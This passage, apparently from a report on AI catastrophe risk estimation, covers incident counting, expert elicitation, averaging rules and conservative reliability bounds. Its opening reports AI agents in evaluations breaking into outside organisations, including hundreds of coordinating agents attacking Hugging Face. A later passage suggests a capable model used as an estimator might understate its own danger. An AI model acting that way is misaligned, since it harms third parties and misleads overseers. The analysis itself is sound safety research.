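Even counting events can be hard, as the largest incident of 2026 shows. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

The incident could count as one failed evaluation or as 700 failures among 1,200 agents, a rate of 58%. The evaluation is the better unit because the agents were exchanging messages, so their decisions to join were not independent. Calculating a rate per evaluation requires knowing how many comparable evaluations OpenAI ran without an incident. One failure in 20 evaluations would be a rate of 5%, while one in 20,000 would be 0.005%.

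Developers' disclosures of individual incidents have the same limitation. In late July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Interpreting that count requires the number of runs, because three breaches in 1,000 runs would suggest a serious weakness in how the company isolates its tests, whereas three in a million might reflect a rare mistake.

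Reports also arrive late. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches occurred in April, but a count made in June would have missed it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had been less observant, the attack might have been reported later or not at all.

If half of all incidents take more than three months to become public, the count for the latest quarter may be less than half the true number. This delay makes recent models look safer than older ones. The opposite error can occur after a well-known incident, when companies search their old logs and find events they had overlooked. The count then rises even if the agents behave as before.

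Nuclear reporting had similar faults at first. Minarick and Kukielka warned that plants had followed different reporting practices and that the rules had changed during the period they studied. A formal reporting requirement began only in mid-1975. The record became comparable from year to year only through common criteria, inspections and repeated analysis. The NRC's programme still excludes security-related reports, so it offers little precedent for analysing deliberate attacks.

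For AI, a useful report would state when the incident happened, when it was discovered, which safeguards were on, which failed, and how many similar runs had no incident. Developers would need to publish the last figure regularly, even in periods with no incidents, and someone must be responsible for doing so. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws, and found no one named in the public record to carry out certain duties, including incident reporting.

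## Eliciting rates from experts

Incident counts and borrowed records often cover only some of the steps leading to the event whose rate an analyst needs. Someone still has to judge how likely the remaining steps are, and engineers usually ask a panel of specialists. Most of the data in the 1978 risk study of Canvey Island came from expert judgement, and HSE later based its limit for accidents with many deaths on the sites there. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting experts to express such judgements as probabilities, along with a measure of how unsure they are.

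### From a question to an estimate

Experts who agree about the facts can still give different rates if the question doesn't define what to count. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how often criminals will use a new AI model to attack hospitals. It could ask experts how many attacks that relied on the model will shut down a hospital's records for more than a day in the year after release. The question "How dangerous is this model for hospitals?" has no right answer, and one expert might respond by counting attempted attacks while another counts successful ones. If both expect the same number of attempts and think 1 in 20 will succeed, their figures will differ by a factor of 20.

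The panel needs people who know hospital networks, criminal groups and AI. Few people know all three, and many decline to take part. For one of SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Experts who accept may worry about AI more than those who decline.

The organiser then trains the experts, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Practice questions with known answers can show an expert that her "90%" ranges contain the true answer only half the time. The organiser also gives all the experts the same evidence, so that their answers do not differ merely because they have read different things.

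Each expert then answers alone, which stops the panel from following its most senior member. The expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, because someone who says "3 attacks a year" might consider 2 to 4 plausible, or 0 to 50. Afterwards the experts discuss their reasons, to expose misread questions and overlooked evidence. They do not have to agree, so each revises their estimates alone.

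Finally, the organiser combines the experts' estimates by a rule chosen beforehand and publishes each estimate with its reasons. Without the individual estimates, a reader can't tell whether an average of 3 came from nine people who all said about 3, or from eight who said 0.1 and one who said 26.

### What to do when experts disagree

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) follows these steps closely and usually gives every expert the same weight. Murray and colleagues used a version of it in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, led the discussion.

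The nuclear industry often uses the SSHAC process, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which designed it for earthquake risk. Experts must represent the full range of interpretations that informed specialists could defend, including theories they reject themselves, and independent reviewers check that they have done so. The process is slow and expensive, but it suits questions on which specialists disagree about the right model as well as the right number.

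Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows. Each expert answers these in addition to the questions of interest. The model scores her on calibration (how often the truth falls inside her ranges) and on information (how narrow the ranges are), and multiplies the two scores.

In a simplified example, two experts each give 90% ranges for ten such questions. Anna's ranges miss once, as expected. Ben's miss five times, which would happen to a well-calibrated expert only about 0.16% of the time. If Anna scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, her weight is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Ben's ranges are much narrower, so he scores 3 for information, but his weight is only 0.0016 × 3 = 0.0048. Anna gets 99% of the total weight because Ben's precision doesn't make up for his poor calibration.

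The weights might reward experts who were just lucky on a few questions. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this by cross-validation on past studies. They set the weights using some of the known answers and scored the weighted panel on the rest. Performance weighting generally did better than equal weighting, which is good evidence that the skill carries over to similar questions. It's much weaker evidence that the skill carries over to AI catastrophes, because the known answers have to come from events that have already happened. An expert who knows last year's ransomware figures well may have no special insight into what criminals could do with a far more capable model.

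### The choice of average

The rule for combining experts' estimates can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose three hypothetical experts put the yearly rate of an event at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the three rates divided by three. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, which amounts to averaging the orders of magnitude.

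| Experts' yearly rates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| The lowest changes to 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0034 | 0.00001 |
| The highest changes to 1 in 10 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |

If the tolerable frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year, the original panel's geometric mean exactly meets it, so no further safeguard is needed. The panel's arithmetic mean is 34 times the tolerable frequency, so a SIL 1 system is needed. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. The geometric mean gives the least worried expert as much influence as anyone else, and if she says the event is impossible, it is zero regardless of the other estimates.

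A tolerable frequency limits the expected number of events, which is a reason to combine experts' rates using the arithmetic mean. Over 30,000 system-years, the three experts expect 300, 3 and 0.03 events. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected number is about 101, whereas the geometric mean of their rates gives 3. Experts may err by orders of magnitude in both directions, which is the usual argument for treating the geometric mean as the best guess at the true rate. Even then, the expected rate is higher than that best guess. For example, an analyst whose best guess is 1 in 10,000, and who is 90% sure it is right to within a factor of ten, has an expected rate of about 2.7 in 10,000 if her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

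An organiser can reasonably discount an extreme answer if, for example, the expert misread the question or has a poor record on questions with known answers. But discounting an answer only because it is extreme hides the possibility that the safeguards are meant to cover.

### Pipes and volcanoes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem when it reconsidered how large a pipe break a reactor's emergency cooling must be able to handle. Its rules covered breaks up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The NRC was considering a smaller limit based on how often pipes of each size break, but there was almost no history of large ruptures. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) describes how the agency instead asked a panel of experts to estimate these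 frequencies.

After a pilot exercise and training, four specialists worked out reference cases from operating experience and from calculations of how cracks grow. The panel members then gave separate estimates, each with a range, for the two main American reactor types, six sizes of break and three periods of a plant's life. They largely agreed on which technical issues mattered, but their estimates varied much more.

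Tregoning and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the shape of the distributions, correlations, overconfidence and the averaging method. The averaging method made the most difference. Geometric averages were close to the panel's medians and generally agreed with operating experience and earlier estimates, apart from increases that the panel attributed to ageing materials. Arithmetic averages were significantly higher, as were mixtures, which treat each expert's whole distribution as equally likely to be right.

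The agreement with experience supports the geometric figures for small breaks, which do happen, but it is much weaker evidence about the largest pipes. Tregoning and colleagues did not recommend one set of frequencies for every use, and NRC staff considered all the sensitivity results, not just the summary figures, when choosing the new break size. Earlier, in a December 2004 letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had recommended revising the draft study before the public saw it.

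A panel of earth scientists faced an even rarer event in 1996, when it estimated the yearly chance that a volcano would disrupt a nuclear waste repository proposed for Yucca Mountain in Nevada. No repository had ever suffered an eruption, but old cones and lava flows in the region gave the panel a record to work from. Much of the judgement lay in deciding how much of that record to use. With illustrative figures, an expert who counts 8 eruptions in a million years across 2,000 square kilometres would give a repository of 4 square kilometres a yearly chance of

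(8 / 1,000,000) × (4 / 2,000) = 1.6 in 100 million.

Another expert might think new volcanoes form only in a 500-square-kilometre zone that includes the site and 6 of the 8 eruptions. That assumption raises the chance to 4.8 in 100 million. Both experts accept the same geological facts, and further digging could help settle which zone is right. Experts on AI catastrophes have no comparable record of past events, and the systems they judge change from one panel to the next.

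### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

SaferAI's cyber study is the most detailed attempt so far to turn expert judgement about AI into estimates of yearly harm. Its scenarios range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the factors in their formula for yearly harm, first with little or no AI and then with AI of increasing ability. In their general method, they write that they eventually aim to support statements such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion" with 90% confidence.

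Two sets of hacking tasks were used to measure AI models' ability. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to get into a small company's network if the group had an AI model that could solve every puzzle up to a certain difficulty. One ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

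The experts differed most on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and these differences grew as the tasks got harder. They differed less on probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed one. Some experts seem to have struggled with the questions. One put a factor at a third of its value without AI, possibly after overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts whose answers were far from the group's did not reliably give wider ranges.

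Because human panels are expensive, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make the estimates for the other eight scenarios. They gave it five personas of cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. On the scenario that people had also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and always within 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

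The combined results suggest that the AI available in late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Models able to complete every benchmark task would raise it considerably further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and uncertainty generally grew with model ability. For the human panel, a small share of very high outcomes pulled the mean above the 75th percentile. This is the arithmetic-mean effect again, because Murray and colleagues drew all the factors from one expert at a time and weighted the experts equally.

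In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often narrowed skewed ranges, leaving out rare, very costly attacks. This error probably explains part of the result. Suppose an attack without AI has a 90% chance of causing $1 million of damage and a 10% chance of causing $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. If an estimator thinks AI doubles the usual damage but gives a narrow range around $2 million, the estimate omits the rare, costly case. The average then falls by about two-thirds, although the estimator believes that attacks have become worse.

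Another part of the language model's reasoning was that current AI tools would create friction for a top-level espionage team. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a November 2025 investigation in which Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against technology companies and government agencies. This is hard to reconcile with the model's reasoning, because a group that found the tools a hindrance would be unlikely to give them most of the work. However, the group may not belong in the top category, and the AI may have done most of the work without adding to the harm.

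Jackson and colleagues raise a more general concern about circularity: the estimator is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. Here, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also set the Cybench score that represented the best current AI, so it was judging how dangerous a model of its own ability would be. A more capable model might have reasons to give a low estimate. Five personas of one model also share its blind spots, which may be why they agreed with each other more than the human experts did. One human specialist reviewed the values for plausibility, which is a weak check for eight scenarios.

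Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so they could still help find the few inputs that change the result. People could then concentrate on those inputs. A safety decision should not rest on the models' estimates of quantities until someone has tested those estimates against real outcomes.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) skipped the intermediate steps and asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

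If those figures were right, AI would add about 1.2 percentage points of risk a year, or at least 1,200 expected deaths. That added risk is 1,200 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for all AI catastrophes. Even if the experts had overstated the increase a hundredfold, AI would still exceed the limit. An imprecise estimate can therefore be enough to show that a limit is exceeded, though it would be much less useful for showing that a developer had met one.

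The condition in the question has since become less hypothetical. By 2025, leading models scored far above individual expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasters had not expected benchmark results to improve so quickly. A panel can give a sensible estimate of what would happen if models had a capability and still be badly wrong about when they will have it.

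Parry and colleagues also checked expert judgement about AI against an experiment, which is rarely possible. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use language models from the summer of 2025, and the rest had only the internet. Before the results were known, 77 people predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

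| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial's estimates were imprecise. But four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so chance alone does not explain why the median forecaster said 27%. The virologists knew the most about the work, yet their forecasts were furthest from the result. They may have found it hard to imagine how a beginner fails, although the panel was too small to show that virologists in general forecast badly.

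The trial shows that both AI studies are weakest where they infer real-world harm from test scores. Models that did very well on a written virology test gave novices no measurable help in the lab. Newer models might help, and a trial of the same design could test whether they do.

When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. A small change is reasonable, because novices using 2025 models are only one possible source of an outbreak. The estimates also moved closer together, but the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result, so some may have followed the group.

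The survey also gives a rough idea of how performance weighting would affect the estimate. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial included none of the panel's virologists. Their initial median outbreak estimate was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full group. In the full group, a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Selecting the best predictors therefore changed the estimate much less than choosing which forecasters in the full group to believe could.

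### A threshold from a network

The University of California, Berkeley, white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes defining a cyber threshold as a probability that would trigger a regulatory response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. It suggests calculating that probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probabilities depend on the factors that point to it.

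In a small invented network, half of the phishing campaigns against a group of companies use a capable AI model, and 40% of the companies have logins that resist phishing. The chance that a campaign succeeds depends on both.

| | Ordinary login | Resistant login |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign with AI | 20% | 2% |
| Campaign without AI | 5% | 1% |

Overall, 8.1% of campaigns succeed. If every attacker adopts AI, the figure rises to 12.8%, which would cross a threshold of, say, 10%. If every company then installs resistant logins, it falls to 2%. When new evidence arrives, the regulator can change one part of the network and see whether the success rate crosses the threshold. SaferAI's models, by contrast, hold defences constant while attackers improve, so they cannot show the effect of better logins.

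The Berkeley proposal illustrates its method with phishing but does not settle on a threshold. It still needs probabilities for every combination of factors, and many of them would have to come from experts. A factor that depends on five others, each with two possible states, needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network cannot contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

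Both approaches also depend on tests that keep up with AI. The best score on Cybench rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to 55% in the autumn of 2025, and Jackson and colleagues report that saturated benchmarks are a growing problem. A model that solves every task is at the top of SaferAI's scale, so a successor twice as good would get the same risk estimate. Harder tests would extend the scale, but the experts would have to answer new questions for them.

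### Asking for the steps or for the total

SaferAI's method assumes that experts judge parts of an attack better than the whole. Some evidence supports this. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that people gave better estimates when they broke a question into parts, and SaferAI's experts said that narrow questions were easier to reason about. Estimating the parts separately also shows where experts disagree. If two experts agree about everything except the number of attackers, police intelligence might resolve the disagreement. If they had estimated only the total, it would not be clear what evidence to look for.

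Multiplying experts' estimates of separate factors can be more or less accurate than asking them for the rate directly, depending on how the errors combine. Suppose there are four factors and experts are typically wrong by a factor of 2 on each. If the errors are independent, some cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4. If they are all in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 16. A direct estimate that is usually within a factor of 6 would be more accurate than the product only in the second case. Errors about AI probably do tend to be in the same direction, since an expert who overrates a model's skill at writing malicious software is likely to overrate its skill at hiding that software.

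SaferAI reduces this problem within an attack by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before. But its models do not link the number of attackers to the profits from attacks. If AI doubles the success rate and the extra money attracts twice as many criminals, harm rises fourfold rather than twofold. Harm may later fall as victims buy better protection. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, because five factors have 10 possible pairs and ten factors have 45. An expert who directly estimates next year's damage can account for these links informally.

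A critic of the step-by-step method can also argue that the greater agreement it produces among experts is misleading. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. Multiplying the agreed parts then replaces their disagreement with the organiser's model. A defender can reply that experts who give a total may each have a different scenario in mind, so they may not be answering the same question.

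For AI, the critic is probably right about the total, because links missing from the models could easily change it by more than the narrow questions improve it. The steps are more useful for deciding which safeguard to strengthen. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on AI risks with the same experts, but a panel could do so with little extra work by asking each member for the total before showing them the product of their answers to the steps. An expert whose direct estimate is $10 billion but whose answers multiply to $500 million then has to explain the difference. If the reason is a missing link between profits and attackers, the organiser can add it to the model.

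## Testing whether an estimate can bear the claim

When an expert notices a missing link, the organiser can add it to the model. A mistake that everyone has overlooked stays in, and for very small probabilities it can matter more than anything in the calculation. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), that is the chance only if the report's reasoning is correct. They write the full probability as

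P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the report's own calculation would hardly change it.

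A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in a risk assessment is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. A careful risk assessment may be more reliable than the average paper, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

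Correcting for a possible flaw nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the risk has almost no room to be lower. Ord and colleagues argue that their formula would not forbid dropping a pencil, even though no proof that this is harmless can be certain. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong, but even a 10% chance that it is right would raise the report's figure from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

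The formula's weak point is P(X | not A). Researchers can study how often arguments fail, but they rarely have data on how often disaster occurs when an argument has failed, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The formula is therefore better at showing that a very low probability estimate lacks support than at providing a new estimate.

Suppose an AI developer calculates a scenario's frequency at 1 in 100 million a year, well within the scenario's share of 1 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the frequency would then be 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected frequency is about 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the share.

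### Colliders and the atmosphere

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven, physicists considered whether it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into a different form of matter. Theory suggested it would not, but they also wanted evidence from nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. One group used the observed rate of supernovae to put the risk below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life. Another used the survival of the Moon and obtained bounds from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

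In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied these bounds by a world population of six billion. The supernova bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest Moon bound allows 60,000. He thought it clear that nobody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Yet the Moon group had at first written that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark only after Kent criticised it. He argued, by comparison with British policy on radioactive waste, that the limit should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

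Kent asked whether people would go ahead with RHIC if the risk were equal to the upper bound. He did not claim that RHIC would kill 120 people on average, since an upper bound only rules out higher risks and the true risk may be anywhere below it, including zero. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. That is a fair objection to treating 120 as a forecast, but it does not answer Kent's question of whether the bound was reassuring by itself.

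The bounds based on the Moon's survival were also looser than they looked. They are set at a strangelet risk that would have given the Moon a 37% chance of surviving until now, so its survival is weak evidence against that risk. By the rule of three, 95% confidence bounds would be three times as high, and the weakest of them would then allow 180,000 expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues also account for the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, there is a 0.3% chance that at least one is. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. If such disasters were common, only people on the lucky planets would be alive to look at the evidence, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than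 it seems. After correcting for this, they still found the risk from accelerators to be very low, below 1 in a trillion a year.

For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the main worry was black holes. The safety analysis gave three arguments that they would not be dangerous. First, any black holes would evaporate. Second, if they did not, current physics suggests they would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged black holes. Third, if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Such arguments work like protection layers. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only once in a million cases. But arguments that share an assumption can fail together, and Kent notes that even the bounds from nature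 rely partly on theory.

The written analysis of the LHC's safety gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure. Ord and colleagues calculated that even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep the LHC's expected toll under 1,000 deaths. They thought such a low value needed its own argument.

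The 1940s calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere did not produce a probability either. In an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton reportedly said that scientists had calculated the risk at slightly less than his limit of 3 in a million. Kent found nothing in the Los Alamos report that could yield such a number. The report argued from established physics that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect. It also noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large.

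Bethe may well have been right about the physics. But if the report had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing something important, the chance of ignition given such an omission had to be below 3 in 1,000 to meet Compton's limit. Designers at the same laboratory overlooked the lithium reaction less than nine years after the first bomb test.

Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, proposed having one team make the case for safety while another tries to find flaws in it. Ord and colleagues recommend much the same, and also recommend having the calculations repeated independently. These measures reduce the chance that the argument is wrong, which usually does more good than lowering an already tiny estimate.

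### What 99% confidence is worth

Assessors of safety software have a version of the formula that doesn't require a guess about what happens if the argument fails. Suppose an expert is confident, with a doubt of x, that a system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than y. In the worst case that fits this belief, the probability is exactly y if she is right, and the system fails every time if she is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then at most

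y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy.

If an expert is 99% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, her doubt x is 0.01, the failure rate y is 0.00001, and the bound is about 1 in 100. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that the bound can never be smaller than x. To claim a rate of 1 in 1,000, an expert who believes the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% sure of that belief.

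This is too pessimistic for any system that has ever worked, because a single success proves it does not always fail. The table applies Bishop and colleagues' method to the same expert as failure-free demands accumulate. In the last column, she is also 90% confident that the software has no faults.

| Failure-free demands | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand | The same, with 90% confidence in no faults |
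|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 100 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 830,000 |

Without the belief in fault-free software, the middle column can never fall below 1 in 100,000, however long the record. Salako and Muhammad defend such bounds against the general complaint that they are too pessimistic, noting that the bounds are only as conservative as the assessor's stated beliefs and evidence allow. Someone who finds the result absurd must know something more about the system and should state it.

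An assessor can usefully add a limit on how bad the system could be. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a newly approved system with a claimed failure probability of one in a billion. If the assessor is 99% sure of the claim, and sure that the true figure is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 1 in 100,000. Tightening the claim to one in a trillion would leave that bound almost unchanged.

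A frontier AI developer can seldom count on a long record or fault-free software, so it usually has to rely on a limit on how bad things could be. Yearly rates need such a limit anyway, because they have no natural maximum. For example, a developer might argue that even if its filter failed completely, no more than ten capable groups a year would try to exploit the failure.

Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station responded to doubts about the plant's protection software by lowering the reliability they required of it. The design required the software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger reliability claim. Later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence.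 An AI developer could similarly claim less reliability for a model's refusals and more for simple controls outside the model.

### The Shuttle and the reactors

Past predictions give some idea of how wrong such claims can be. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that answers ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

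NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. That is one loss per 68 flights, although two losses are consistent with any true rate from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

NASA later used its risk model and 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct the Shuttle's risk at different points in the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) found that the risk had changed in steps, without the steady improvement that reliability models usually assume, and that it could rise when NASA gave up safety margin for performance. Because this reconstruction relied on hindsight, it does not show what a careful analyst could have calculated before the first flight. NASA's earliest risk assessments had been very pessimistic. According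 to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), the agency's use of risk assessment methods grew significantly after *Challenger*.

The record for reactors is less clear. The detailed assessments of American plants from the early 1980s imply that about 1.2 cases of severe core damage should have occurred in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If the assessments are right, the chance of seeing none was 30%, so the absence of any cases does not contradict them.

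Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as three accidents gives an observed rate of 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, however, and counting each separately gives a total of five and a rate of 2.5. The higher figure is better for estimating how often a reactor melts down, but the lower one is better for judging how much evidence there is, because a single tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors.

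The world's operating record can't confirm a claim of 1 in 100,000 for a new reactor design. Even if all three accidents were excluded, because Chernobyl's design was unlike Western ones or because operators have since fixed the causes, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 1.5 per 10,000. The record does count against 1 in 100,000 as an average for the reactors that have actually run. If they had all met that figure, the chance of three or more separate accidents would have been about 1 in 900.

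### The mean or a high percentile

Even when an analyst states her uncertainty honestly, whether a scenario meets a limit can depend on which statistic is compared with it. Suppose her best guess for the scenario's rate is 1 in a million per year, her 95th percentile is 30 in a million, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The small chance of a much higher rate raises the mean to about 8.5 in a million. Against a limit of 10 in a million, the scenario passes on the mean but fails on the 95th percentile. By her estimate, there is a 13% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit.

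The mean can be a stricter test than a high percentile. If the analyst instead assigns a 96% probability to a rate of 1 in a million and a 4% probability to a rate of 1 in 1,000, her 95th percentile is only 1 in a million, but her mean is 41 in a million, about four times the limit. The percentile does not reflect how bad the remaining cases are, which is a serious defect when those cases are the reason for having a limit.

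The mean is the natural figure to compare with a tolerable frequency, because a tolerable frequency limits the expected number of events. Bishop and colleagues give a similar reason for using the mean when a component's failure probability feeds into calculations for a larger system. The mean of the expert's distribution is her probability that the component will fail on the next demand. Means can also be added across scenarios to give the mean of the total, which is not generally true of 95th percentiles.

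The percentile, unlike the mean, shows how likely the developer is to be breaking the limit, and a regulator may reasonably refuse a 13% chance of that even if the mean is acceptable. The regulator should choose which test to use before seeing the estimate. The analyst also needs to know the test in advance because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, a prior that is cautious for one test may not be cautious for the other.

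### Bands instead of points

Few estimates of AI risk are precise enough to justify a mean of 8.5 in a million. Where there is little or no historical data, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors place the likelihood and severity of an AI harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Their framework also requires assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and to leave a buffer for unforeseen risks.

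An illustrative scenario has 1 to 10 serious attempts a year. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them would succeed without safeguards, and the safeguards fail between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10. Multiplying the lower ends and then the upper ends gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year. If the limit is 1 in a million a year, the scenario exceeds it anywhere in that range. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the range includes values above and below it, so the estimate cannot show whether the scenario meets the limit. A point estimate of 3 in 10,000 would hide that uncertainty.

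Bands are more defensible when the evidence cannot distinguish values within a band, or when every value in it leads to the same decision. They work badly near an edge, since 9 in a million and 11 in a million fall into different bands while 11 and 90 share one. A safeguard that cuts the risk by a factor of three may not move a scenario to a lower band, in which case the developer would get no credit for it. For measurable parts of a scenario, such as how often a filter fails in tests, an ordinary estimate with a range is better.

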